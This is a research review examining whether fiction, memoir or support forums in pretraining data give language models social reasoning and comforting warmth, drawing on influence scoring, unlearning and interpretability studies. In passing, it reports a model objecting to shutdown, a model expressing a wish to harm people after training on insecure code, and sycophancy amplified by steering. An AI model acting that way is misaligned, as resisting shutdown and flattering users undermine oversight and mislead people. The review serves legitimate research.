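These scores are averages per document, so they don't reflect how much of each kind of text the model was trained on. The whole corpus has about 34,000 documents in the book-club bin, with 10 million tokens, or roughly 0.0005% of the labelled text. Literature crossed with Creative Writing has 10.7 million documents, about 315 times as many. If the average story had a hundredth of the influence of the average book-club page, the stories would still have about three times as much influence in total.

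When the researchers weighted the scores by the amount of text, technical writing and tutorials made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA. Those bins contain so much text that a small benefit per document adds up. Influence per document is the right measure for choosing a few thousand extra training documents, but tracing where an existing model's ability came from requires the weighted total. By that total, nothing in the study points to novels, memoirs or support forums as the main source of social reasoning.

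The near-neutral score for Creative Writing does not rule out fiction as an influence either, because a large body of text can contribute a good deal while scoring close to average. The published settings also list a limit of 1,024 tokens with truncation, which suggests that the researchers scored only the beginning of longer documents. The average document classified as both Literature and Creative Writing has about 4,400 tokens. If so, the scores would miss most of a typical story, including scenes where characters face the consequences of what they did at the start.

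### Forgetting the influential documents

Influence scores are only estimates, so Matlin and colleagues checked them by unlearning. They trained a small add-on that made the OLMo 3 base model forget chosen documents, while trying to preserve its performance on text from other topics. For each of the 24 topics, they compared a version that forgot the 200 documents with the most influence on a given test with a version that forgot random documents from the same topic. They repeated this three times, for 72 comparisons per test. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model lost when it forgot the influential documents than when it forgot the random ones.

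| Test | Median extra loss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The result is clear for SocialIQA, weak for MMLU STEM, absent for MMLU Social Sciences and slightly reversed for ARC-Challenge. The first version of the study describes the random and influential sets as equal in size, but an online companion, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones. If *Capabilibara* is correct, the SocialIQA result is more impressive, because forgetting five times as many random documents did less damage than forgetting the influential ones.

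This experiment supports a narrower claim than the bin scores do. Both versions forgot documents from the same topic, so the comparison shows that the scores can pick out the more important documents within a topic, but not that one topic matters more than another. The experiment also doesn't test genres, because each topic mixes all 24 formats.

A simpler comparison, in which the model unlearned 2,000 documents from one topic at a time, was less encouraging. Unlearning documents from a typical topic lowered SocialIQA accuracy about as much as unlearning documents drawn at random from the whole corpus, so most of these losses probably come from the unlearning procedure itself. Unlearning Education & Jobs documents did the most damage overall, lowering SocialIQA accuracy by 2.7 points.

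SocialIQA accuracy also seems to be unusually easy to reduce. In a separate experiment, the researchers chose documents to forget for their influence on ARC-Challenge, but accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.8 on SocialIQA. In another, the damage to SocialIQA was 8.6 times the average damage to the other three tests when the model forgot influential documents about literature, and 11.6 times when it forgot random ones. SocialIQA evidently suffers more than the other tests regardless of how the documents are chosen. This sensitivity will tend to widen its gap in the main comparison too, so the contrast between 1.6 points for SocialIQA and almost nothing elsewhere overstates how much better the scores work for social questions.

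All of these figures come from one model with 7 billion parameters. HCAI-Lab lists repeats of the unlearning test on two other open models, Comma and DCLM, each with its own corpus.

### Wider tests of social understanding

SocialIQA's profile could reflect its particular style of question, so Matlin and colleagues scored the same documents against a wider set of tests covering beliefs, negotiation, moral judgement, bias and implied meaning. They gave most weight to six tests on which the model did much better than guessing.

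The book-club bin had a positive score on all six tests, averaging +4.7, but the interpersonal pattern otherwise largely disappeared. On NegotiationToM, which asks what people in a negotiation want and believe, eighteen of the top twenty bins were documentation, academic writing, legal notices or structured data. Across the six tests, the highest-scoring text contained less social and emotional language than the average bin. The bin that most consistently helped with social tests was Politics crossed with Documentation, but it scored just as high on the science tests used for comparison. The preference for conversation and relationships therefore seems to be more a feature of SocialIQA than of social reasoning in general.

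Unlearning gave a very different result for three parts of ToMBench, a test of theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people think, feel and intend. These parts, which seem especially relevant to comforting people, test whether a model can take a hint, recognise a faux pas, and understand why a character says something that isn't literally true. Unlearning text about Social Life lowered the model's accuracy on them by 24.4 percentage points, after subtracting the loss in a control run. Unlearning science text changed it by less than one point. Accuracy on simple questions about false beliefs was unaffected, so the model had not generally lost the ability to track what people think.

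Recognising a faux pas is much closer to comforting someone than predicting why Jordan leaned in is, because a model has to recognise why a remark hurts to avoid making it. The result suggests that text about families, friends and relationships teaches something that other text doesn't. But it points to a topic rather than a genre, because the Social Life topic includes advice threads, blogs and stories.

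The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate comes from three parts and three repeats, with a 95% interval of 11 to 38 points. On the study's primary measure of accuracy, the loss was only 12 points. The base model also reached the ceiling on several parts of ToMBench, which makes the measurements less reliable.

The influence scores did not predict this result. Forgetting Social Life did more damage than forgetting any of the other 23 topics, but the topic's influence score was middling, and the two rankings had a correlation of about zero across all topics. Unlearning is the more direct test, since it changes the model and measures what happens. Influence scores alone would not have identified the topic that seems to matter most, so there is good reason to be cautious about the near-neutral score for Creative Writing, which no unlearning experiment has checked.

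### Attributing a character instead of a skill

The results so far concern skill, but a model's comforting replies could also come from characters in its training text. The best-known influence result of this kind is about self-preservation. Grosse and colleagues (2023) studied a reply in which a model objected to being shut down. For their largest model, the most influential passages were mostly science fiction about machines that behave like people and often want to survive.

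Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was imitating familiar kinds of characters. If the model had worked out for itself that being shut down would interfere with its goals, one might expect the top passages to involve planning, and they didn't. The researchers considered this weak evidence, because an ability to plan might come from so many documents that none stands out.

Sympathy for the bereaved appears almost everywhere in human writing, while machines that plead for their lives appear only in a small and distinctive part of it. The result about these machines therefore gives little reason to think that kind characters in novels taught the Assistant to be kind. A short list of top passages would also be poor evidence about genres, since the top ten could all come from novels even if millions of forum replies contributed more in total.

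Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is the trait closest to comfort that researchers have recently traced to training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it with a persona vector, which takes far less compute than calculating influence. The researchers added or subtracted this vector while each model wrote replies, and had another model judge how sycophantic and coherent the replies were. They then measured how strongly the post-training data pointed in the vector's direction.

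The example conversations were about as sycophantic as the preference data, and both were more sycophantic than the average training example. Only OLMo 3, among the models compared, had preference data that scored higher than its example conversations. Sycophancy could therefore come from the example conversations as much as from preference training, which many people blame because raters may reward flattery. The same could be true of a warm manner, although the study didn't measure warmth.

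The projection measures what a text resembles, which may differ from how training on it affects a model. A novel about a flatterer might score high on sycophancy but teach a model that flatterers are contemptible. Still, the same measurement with a vector for warmth would give researchers a first look at pretraining genres using little compute. They could run samples of novels, memoirs and support threads through a base model, see which score highest on warmth, and then use their computing budget to test those genres.

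### From choosing an answer to comforting someone

A multiple-choice question about a bereaved person doesn't test most of what makes a reply comforting. SocialIQA might describe Alex, whose dog has just died, and ask how Alex feels. The model has to recognise that "heartbroken" is more likely than "relieved". It doesn't have to decide whether to talk about the dog or ask about Alex, how long to discuss the grief before mentioning practical matters, or what to do when Alex replies that the death was his fault. Alex never reads the answer, so the model's manner towards him doesn't affect its score.

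Matlin and colleagues averaged the gradients of all 10,000 SocialIQA questions before comparing them with the documents, so even the questions about reactions and feelings are hard to isolate. If stories helped with feelings while tutorials helped with questions about what someone will do next, the average would hide the difference. Scoring the reaction questions separately would show whether Creative Writing is still near neutral for them.

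The scores also reflect only the correct answers, so a document that only taught the model more words for moods, "relieved" as well as "heartbroken", could score highly. Scoring documents on the difference between a supportive reply and a dismissive one would avoid this.

That experiment now takes much less computation because HCAI-Lab has released the gradients of the 5.68 million documents. These took 20,000 GPU-hours to compute, but researchers can reuse them for new queries. Computing the gradients for the tests took only about 20 hours. Researchers could write several hundred such pairs of replies, score them against the same documents, and compare the result with SocialIQA's profile. If the two profiles were unrelated, social reasoning would be a poor stand-in for comfort in tracing studies, even if the scores predicted well what happens when a model forgets.

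## Removing genres, or training on one at a time

Influence scores only predict the effect of a small change to the training text. To measure what a genre contributes, researchers have to change the text and train a model on it, or at least alter a finished model. They can do this in four ways, each suited to a different question.

| Design | Question it answers | Cost per genre | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
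| Leave one genre out | Does the model need this genre when it has all the others? | A full training run | Misses whatever other genres also teach |
| Train on one genre only | What can this genre teach by itself? | A full training run, though often of a small model | Counts missing general knowledge against the genre |
| Continue pretraining on one genre | What does more of this genre add to a finished base model? | A fraction of a full run | Mixes the effect of the genre with forgetting of other text |
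| Unlearn one genre | What does a trained model lose when it becomes bad at predicting this genre? | Very little | Damages abilities that came from other text |

The only direct test of whether a model needs a genre is to leave that genre out of its training. Continued pretraining on one genre can miss a real contribution, because a base model already trained on millions of stories may gain little from more of them. Its score may then stay the same even if the earlier stories contributed to it.

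### Why the credit doesn't add up

Suppose researchers train four versions of a model, and judges score each version's supportive replies out of 100. The numbers here are invented.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Full corpus | 70 |
| Without fiction | 69 |
| Without memoir | 69 |
| Without both | 58 |

Removing either genre alone lowers the score by 1 point, but removing both lowers it by 12, because either genre can largely substitute for the other. Removing only one genre at a time would make both look unimportant, however many genres were tested. It also wouldn't distinguish this case from one in which the two effects simply add, so that removing both lowers the score by 2 points, to 68.

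The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is a standard way to divide the 12 points. Start with the corpus that has neither genre, add the genres one at a time, and average what each one adds over every possible order. If fiction comes first, it raises the score from 58 to 69, a gain of 11. If it comes second, it raises the score from 69 to 70, a gain of 1. Therefore:

value of fiction = (11 + 1) / 2 = 6

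Memoir also gets 6, and the shares add up to 12.

The Shapley value divides credit between genres, but it doesn't predict the result of any experiment. Removing fiction from this corpus, for example, would not lower the score by 6 points. The Shapley value can also conceal how genres work together. Suppose instead that novels teach a model to recognise grief, forums teach it how to address a grieving person, and a good reply requires both. The model might then score 70 with both genres and 58 if either or both are missing. Removing either genre lowers the score by 12 points, so the separate losses add up to 24, twice the loss from removing both. Yet the Shapley value is again 6 for each genre. Researchers should therefore publish the score for every combination of genres, not just the Shapley values.

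Testing every combination of genres is difficult because the number of combinations doubles with each added genre. Three genres require eight models, and WebOrganizer's 24 formats would require nearly 17 million.

### Models trained on one register

Myntti and colleagues trained twelve single-register models with 1.71 billion parameters each. Training each model on 100 billion tokens took about 10,750 GPU-hours. The researchers then averaged each model's accuracy over nine multiple-choice tests. The table shows the averages for most of these models and for one trained on the full web mix.

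| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages labelled both how-to and informational | 46.5% |
| Full web mix | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things and people | 45.2% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Opinion (reviews, opinion blogs, sermons) | 44.7% |
| Narrative (news and blogs) | 44.1% |
| Interactive discussion (forums) | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News only | 41.8% |
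| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Descriptive and how-to text did best, and forums ranked seventh of twelve. But the tests mostly cover science, general knowledge and physical common sense. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of them measures the poetic ability one would expect a model to learn from lyrics. None measures consolation either, so the forum-trained model could be the best of the twelve at consoling people despite its rank.

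Different text helped on SocialIQA, the only test of social reasoning. The Narrative and Opinion models did well on it, although the Narrative model barely beat guessing on ARC-Challenge. News makes up about three quarters of the Narrative register, yet the News model trailed the Narrative model on every test except MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The text that helps with social questions is therefore probably the rest of the register, which is largely blogs. This is some evidence in favour of personal writing, the closest thing to memoir in this scheme.

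It is only weak evidence, because SocialIQA scores hardly changed during training. The largest improvement between the first checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, and the last was about 3 percentage points. The Narrative model improved by this much, but so did the model trained on pages that were both how-to and informational. Models this small may learn too little social reasoning for the choice of genre to matter much.

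The researchers also trained models on equal mixtures of registers. The best mixture combined how-to, informational, descriptive and opinion text and scored 47.5%. Adding Narrative text lowered the score to 47.2%, and then adding Interactive Discussion lowered it to 46.4%. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so every new register displaced some of the others. Forum text apparently helped less on these tests than the text it replaced, but that doesn't mean it was harmful. The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance.

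### Novels alongside an encyclopedia

Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, directly compared training with and without novels using BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels from the self-publishing site Smashwords. Because the totals match, the experiment shows the effect of replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels.

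As expected, training on novels helped the model predict novels. On novels that neither version had seen, the version trained with fiction guessed 66% of hidden words correctly, and the version trained without it guessed 54%. Their losses were 1.66 and 2.38, equivalent to choosing among about five and eleven equally likely words.

On unseen Wikipedia articles, the version with fiction did slightly worse overall, at 63% compared with 65%, but it was consistently better at a couple of dozen words, including "you", "she", "him", "could", "would", "know" and "want". Fiction evidently taught it something about people, possibilities and states of mind that carried over to encyclopedia articles. The benefit came from following people through a text rather than from knowing more names, since "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the words on which it did worst relative to the other version.

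Roland and So then looked for the passages in unseen novels that became most predictable when fiction was added to the training text. Every passage in their sample had more than one character. In one, a woman in a hospital bed tells her lover to go home and rest, and sees from his clenched jaw that he wants to argue. Inferring a wish from someone's expression is close to the skill of recognising grief in a message that never mentions it.

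This supports the claim that fiction can teach the skill, but the comparison is only with Wikipedia, which contains very little conversation. Support forums are also full of "you", "know" and "want", so adding 500 million words of forum threads might have had the same effect. The experiment also gives little evidence that fiction makes a model kind. The most informative passages include violence and characters exerting power over each other, and a model could learn a lot about people from these without learning to comfort them.

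### Books and newspapers in Norway

In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers demanded compensation for the use of their material in AI training, and the government asked the National Library for evidence. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiments, which combine leaving text out with continued pretraining.

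The researchers trained one model with 7 billion parameters on a corpus of 40 billion words that excluded the publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers, and another on a corpus of 82 billion words that included them. Each took 50,000 GPU-hours. They then continued training the first model on nine subsets of the publishers' text, including about 117,000 fiction books and 360,000 nonfiction books. These runs took 4,800 to 9,100 GPU-hours each, less than a fifth of the time needed to train either of the original models.

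The researchers tested the models on 28 Norwegian tasks. Adding books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, while adding fiction seemed to reduce it. The tasks cover skills such as translation, summarising, grammar and world knowledge. The closest to emotional support are judging whether a professional review is positive or negative and answering questions about everyday life. The results are therefore weak evidence against the theory that novels are important, since fiction could lower a model's average on these tasks and still make it better at emotional support.

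The design also leaves other explanations for the poor result. Every continued run had the same number of steps, but the nonfiction collection has 2.3 times as many words as the fiction collection, so the model trained on fiction would have repeated its text 2.3 times as often. No run continued on the original mix, so it is hard to separate the effect of training on novels from the effect of training on only one kind of text. The comparison between the two full models is also imperfect, because the publishers' text accounts for only 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. The researchers also added foreign-language text to keep the proportions of the languages constant.

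Newspapers helped in this study, at least together with books, but the model that Myntti and colleagues trained on news alone was among their weaker ones. Differences in language and quality may explain some of this, since one study used Norwegian newspapers and the other English web pages. But the results are also compatible, because text that produces a weak model by itself can still add something that a mixture lacks. The choice of design also matters for compensation. If payments depended on what a model loses when one genre is missing, the fiction and memoir writers in the invented example above would together be paid for 2 points, although their work contributed 12.

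### Making a model forget books

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) made an early use of unlearning for this purpose in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*. They made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 forget 48 kinds of text, one at a time, using 2,000 samples of each. They reversed ordinary training by changing the parameters to *raise* the loss on those samples. Whenever the model also got worse at other text, they paused and retrained it on other text until it recovered. They stopped once the chosen text was as hard for the model to predict as a scrambled version had been before unlearning.

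The table compares SocialIQA accuracy after forgetting books with the original score and with the other runs.

| What the model forgot | SocialIQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 48.5% |
| Books | 43.3% |
| Code from GitHub | 39.8% |
| Solutions to programming exercises (average of 17 runs) | 45.6% |
| Average of all 48 runs | 45.0% |

Forgetting books lowered the score by 5.2 points compared with the original model. However, all 48 runs lowered the score, by 3.4 points on average, and even forgetting solutions to programming exercises, which have no people in them, lowered it by 2.8 points. Only about 2 points of the loss from forgetting books therefore seem to be specific to books and could reflect social reasoning that books teach. Forgetting GitHub code lowered the score considerably more than forgetting books did. Matlin and colleagues later dealt with the problem of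 choosing a baseline by comparing documents with random ones from the same topic.

The result for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, is much clearer. Accuracy was 46.7% after the model forgot books, and between 54.5% and 66.6% after it forgot other kinds of text. Books seem to matter more for everyday knowledge than for answering questions about people's feelings and motives. Neither result shows whether novels were responsible, because the Books corpus doesn't separate fiction from nonfiction.

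Unlearning continues until the model predicts novels about as poorly as scrambled words, and this stopping rule probably makes it forget too much. A model trained without novels would still predict them far better than scrambled text, because it would have learned English from other sources. Roland and So's version of BERT, trained only on Wikipedia, correctly predicted 54% of the hidden words in novels. The unlearning must therefore remove some general knowledge of English too, which may be why every run lowered scores on SocialIQA.

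Zhao and colleagues also tried to identify kinds of text that can replace one another. They compared the pattern of losses across 19 abilities and found, for example, that making a model forget economics papers had almost the same effects as making it forget statistics papers. They inferred that such corpora are partly redundant, but similar losses don't show that one corpus can make up for the absence of the other. In the invented example, removing fiction or memoir alone lowered the score by 1 point, whether removing both lowered it to 58 or 68. To find out whether two kinds of text are substitutes, researchers have to remove them together.

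### A personality test for a literary model

All these studies measured knowledge and reasoning. In *Experiences Build Characters* (March 2026), Wang, Zhuang and Liu measured something closer to character. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, then gave each version a personality test.

They took their text from the Pile, a public collection of named sources, and drew 68.6 million tokens from each source, the size of the smallest one, Project Gutenberg. They made eleven variants, each from a single source or a combination that GPT-5 suggested. The Literary Classicist continued training on Gutenberg alone, and the Cultural Scholar on Gutenberg and Wikipedia. It isn't clear whether variants with several sources had 68.6 million tokens in total or from each source, so some may have had two or three times as much training as others.

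The test, the Machine Personality Inventory, has about 1,000 items. The model rates how accurately statements describe it, and its answers are scored from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" traits of human personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeableness is the relevant trait here because it covers being kind, sympathetic and considerate.

| Model | Continued on | Agreeableness | Standard deviation of answers |
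|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Mathematician | Scientific papers, mathematics | 3.14 | 1.43 |
| Inventive Technologist | Hacker News, GitHub | 3.11 | 1.14 |
| Business Advisor | Enron emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 3.08 | 1.28 |
| Original Llama-3-8B | Nothing | 3.07 | 1.39 |
| Literary Classicist | Gutenberg | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Cultural Scholar | Gutenberg, Wikipedia | 3.01 | 1.30 |
| Technical Communicator | Stack Exchange, GitHub | 2.88 | 1.22 |
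| Legal Analyst | US court opinions | 2.86 | 1.11 |

The remaining four variants scored between 2.98 and 3.05. Training on classic literature lowered agreeableness by only 0.04 points, and the variant trained on mathematics was the most agreeable.

Even the differences between the highest- and lowest-scoring models may be noise. If the items divide evenly among the traits, about 200 measure agreeableness. With a typical standard deviation of 1.3, the average of 200 independent answers has a standard error of about 0.09. Twelve models with identical personalities would then typically show a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest scores, and the actual gap is 0.28. Wang and colleagues report no significance tests or repeated training runs.

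The scores may not measure the models' traits at all, because they are close to what random answers would give. A model answering at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original Llama averaged 3.07 on agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 1.39, and the averages for all twelve models on all five traits lie between 2.75 and 3.46. These are base models, which have no Assistant character to describe, so it may not be meaningful to ask them what they are like.

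The training did change the models in other ways. The Literary Classicist's accuracy on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU fell from 53.0% to 48.4%. Its neuroticism score also fell from 3.14 to 2.75, the largest change in that trait for any variant. The drop in neuroticism might be a real effect, but with eleven variants and five traits, a large change could also appear by chance among the 55 comparisons.

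Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim to establish a causal link between the language of the training text and a model's personality. They measured five features of each variant's text and predicted how each feature would affect a trait, for example that text full of commands would make a model more extraverted. A simple test, using their own figures, is whether the features and traits correlate across the eleven variants.

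| Feature of the text | Trait | Predicted direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Extraversion | Positive | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Openness | Positive | −0.13 |
| Sentence length | Conscientiousness | Positive | +0.34 |
| Swings between positive and negative sentiment | Neuroticism | Positive | −0.32 |
| Impersonal rather than personal pronouns | Agreeableness | Negative | −0.09 |

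Three of the five correlations have the wrong sign. With only eleven variants, a correlation needs to be about 0.6 or larger to be statistically significant, and none is close to that.

The paper explains each exception separately. The mathematical text has by far the most commands, but the variant trained on it isn't especially extraverted, supposedly because mathematicians' use of "we" makes the model a "polite lecturer". The Technical Communicator's text uses even more personal pronouns, but that variant is disagreeable, supposedly because programmers' forums are full of frustration. With five features and eleven variants, one can find an explanation like this for almost any pattern. A causal test would be to train models on two versions of the same text, one with the commands and one with them rewritten as statements.

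The study is also a poor test of fiction in general. To respect copyright, the researchers left out Books3, a collection of mostly modern books, and OpenSubtitles, which contains film and television dialogue. That left old novels, and none of the other sources was a support forum or a collection of memoirs. The amount of text was small too. The Norwegian researchers continued training for 10,000 steps. If those steps were as large as in their main runs, they used about 40 billion tokens, almost 600 times as much as Gutenberg provided here.

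Finally, questionnaire answers don't measure behaviour. Kumar and colleagues found that people's descriptions of their own empathy predicted almost nothing about how they comforted someone, and there is little reason to trust a base model's description more. The Literary Classicist might write better condolences than the original Llama, but no one has tested this.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured how well a model supports someone in distress. An experiment to measure this would need to vary at least fiction, memoir and support forums in an open corpus such as Dolma 3. Including or excluding each of the three gives eight mixes. A ninth should leave out a similar amount of unrelated text, such as product pages, to show the effect of removing that much text of any kind. The researchers would have to remove every copy of the excluded documents, then read a sample of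 what remained to see how much the classifiers had missed.

All nine mixes should have the same number of tokens. The fairest way to replace a removed genre is with more of the remaining text in its existing proportions, rather than with one genre such as news. Each mix should have enough distinct text that some aren't repeated much more than others, which was a problem with the Norwegian fiction collection.

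Each mix also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which set the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Suppose that scores from runs that differ only in their seed typically fall 1 point from their average on the 100-point scale. This number is also invented, because nobody has measured it for emotional support. With three runs per mix, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. That is small enough to detect the 12-point loss from removing both fiction and memoir in the earlier example, but not the 1-point loss from removing one of them. Detecting the 1-point loss reliably would take about 16 runs per mix.

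The researchers should then give every model identical post-training, with the same conversations in the same order. They should also test the base models, in case post-training hides a difference between them.

The main outcome should be the quality of open-ended support. Each model would reply to several hundred messages about bereavement, illness, quarrels and job loss, including some from people whose plans a caring friend would oppose. It would also hold longer conversations. People would compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them, perhaps with a model judge adding more comparisons. The researchers should also report SocialIQA and a test of general ability. If removing fiction lowered all three equally, the model would be worse in general, and the result wouldn't show a specific effect on emotional support.

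With nine mixes and three runs each, the experiment requires 27 models. Training them at the size that Myntti and colleagues used would take about 290,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than the 270,000 that de la Rosa and colleagues used for their whole project. But models of that size barely improve at SocialIQA, so they may be too weak to comfort anyone. Training models with 7 billion parameters instead, using the Norwegian figure for GPU-hours per model, would raise the total to 1.35 million. That is about as many as the single training run of the larger OLMo 3 model took, so the experiment would be expensive for a university, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

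Removing genres in combination would make the result interpretable even if removing fiction alone had no effect. If support stayed good without fiction but became much worse without both fiction and memoir, the two genres would be substitutes. If it stayed good without fiction, memoir and forums, the rest of the corpus or the post-training must be enough to teach it.

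## Separating what pretraining supplies from what later training adds

Even if removing fiction from pretraining makes a base model clumsy with a bereaved user, post-training might make it as kind as a model trained with fiction. Users would then notice almost no effect from fiction, although it had contributed a good deal to the base model. How likely this is depends on how much of an Assistant's warmth comes from post-training, and there are two main views on that.

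### Picking a character or training one

The first view is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. They hold that a base model learns to imitate a wide range of characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about who the Assistant is, because it shifts the model towards the sort of person who would have written that reply. This would explain why training a model to slip security flaws into code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. It would also explain why the effect disappears if the user asks for insecure code, presumably because someone who supplies it on request needn't be malicious.

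Someone who writes patient, considerate answers about spreadsheets and tax forms would probably also be gentle with a person whose dog has died. A model post-trained on such answers might therefore comfort people well, even if its post-training included no supportive conversations. Marks and colleagues expect training to work this way because adapting a character the model can already play is simpler than building a new one.

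They acknowledge that it is unclear how much post-training can teach from scratch. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models apparently learned to solve hard chess puzzles that they could not solve before. They also acknowledge that researchers may find representations that survive from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable to the theory than it is.

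On the second view, Assistants are warm because developers and raters train them to be. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, accept this as a partial explanation, since the company trains Claude to respond warmly. Anthropic added "character training" to its post-training with Claude 3, and named patient listening among the traits it admires. In its account of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It bases the rewards on people's feedback about how Claude should act and on data it generated from its own ideas about Claude's character.

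The company also reports that in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of scenarios, while two later models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, did so in 78% and 86%. These results only suggest an effect of later training, because the models may also differ in pretraining, and an appropriate response involves more than warmth, such as mentioning a helpline without being overbearing.

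Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 to push back against users, then reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, a model of the same generation, because the pushback could feel excessive. When the models continued old conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Haiku corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 10%. Anthropic attributes the gap to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. If that is right, a developer can adjust this balance considerably in post-training, without changing the pretraining corpus.

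Both views could be partly true of the same model. If post-training contained nothing about feelings, the Assistant would still be fairly comforting under the first view but not under the second. Nobody seems to have run that experiment, so the evidence comes from looking inside models at different stages of training.

### Emotion vectors before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues, whose emotion vectors respond to the message about the dog, built those vectors from stories. They listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels each one. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, that makes 1,200 stories for each emotion, or about 205,000 altogether. They recorded the model's internal activity while it processed each story, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion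 is the average activity for its stories minus the average across all emotions:

*v*(sad) = average activity on sad stories − average activity on all stories

They then removed the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these had sometimes affected the measurements for reasons unrelated to emotion.

To separate the user's mood from the tone of the reply, the researchers wrote eight messages in which the two should differ. In one, the user has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they're nothing. In another, the user has put their entire retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. They measured each vector at the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The "loving" vector rose between these two points in all eight cases.

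Activity at the colon also predicted the emotional tone of the reply's first 20 tokens, with a correlation of 0.87 (about 76% of the variation), compared with 0.59 (about 35%) for activity at the end of the user's message. The model evidently sets the tone of its reply before writing the first word, and doesn't simply copy the user's tone.

Correlations can't show that the vectors affect the model's behavior, so the researchers also steered the model by adding a vector to its activations as it ran. In one experiment, Claude chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

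Steering with the "loving" vector is more relevant to comfort. Adding the vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. With the vector added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to paint with intention. The vector apparently adds an affectionate tone without the judgement that good support also needs. The researchers didn't test whether it improves replies to grieving people.

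The researchers also compared the finished model with its base version, using the same vectors. The two models' patterns of activity just before the reply had a correlation of 0.67 on emotionally charged prompts and 0.83 on neutral ones. Post-training had made the Assistant more subdued. Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "sad" became more active, while "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" became less so. These changes were nearly the same for charged and neutral prompts, with a correlation of 0.90. Post-training therefore seems to have altered the Assistant's general mood, and these measurements show little sign that it separately taught the model about people in distress.

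In one prompt, a user says they have stopped talking to most people because only Claude really listens. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both the base and post-trained versions of the model. The base version said it was honoured by the user's trust, expressed some concern, and said it hoped to keep their "special connection". The post-trained version told the user plainly that cutting off friends and family was a warning sign. In this case, at least, the affection was there before post-training, which mainly added frankness.

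This fits the persona selection model well, but the base version's warmth may not have come from human writing. When asked how it felt about being retired, the base model described itself as an assistant made to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". That is Anthropic's phrase, and it wasn't in the user's message, so the base model had presumably learned it from text by or about earlier assistants. It could have learned their warmth from the same text. Some of the warmth a model gets from pretraining may therefore originate in the post-training of earlier models.

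### Why a vector found with stories doesn't point to stories

The emotion vectors in this study come from stories that Claude wrote for the experiment, after its training was over. The study used the stories to measure a representation that already existed, so the vectors are not evidence that the representation came from fiction. A representation that responds to stories could have formed from forum threads, memoirs or customer complaints.

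The researchers' other tests support this possibility. They built a second set of vectors from dialogues, and the two sets responded similarly to new stories, with one accounting for about two thirds of the variation in the other on average. They also replaced the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and the vectors barely changed. The model uses much the same representation of sadness for the Assistant, a user and a character in a story. That makes an origin in pretraining plausible, because a model encounters all those kinds of speaker there. It also makes the genre harder to identify, since a representation this general could have come from almost any text with people in it.

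The study locates a mechanism, a step between the user's message and the reply. To find the mechanism's source, someone at Anthropic would have to use an attribution method to search Claude's training corpus for documents that strengthen the "loving" vector, or remove a genre from the corpus, retrain the model and see whether the vector still forms.

### Traits in the first fraction of pretraining

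Open models let researchers watch representations form. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) searched 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for persona vectors for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers gave it text to continue. The text described a character called Alex, who had the trait in one version and its opposite in the other, and put him in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet. Another model judged which continuations were coherent and showed the intended trait. The persona vector is the model's average activity on the continuations with the trait minus its average activity on those with the opposite. To test a vector, the researchers added it to the model's activity on new prompts and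 measured how much the judge's score for the trait rose on a scale of 0 to 100.

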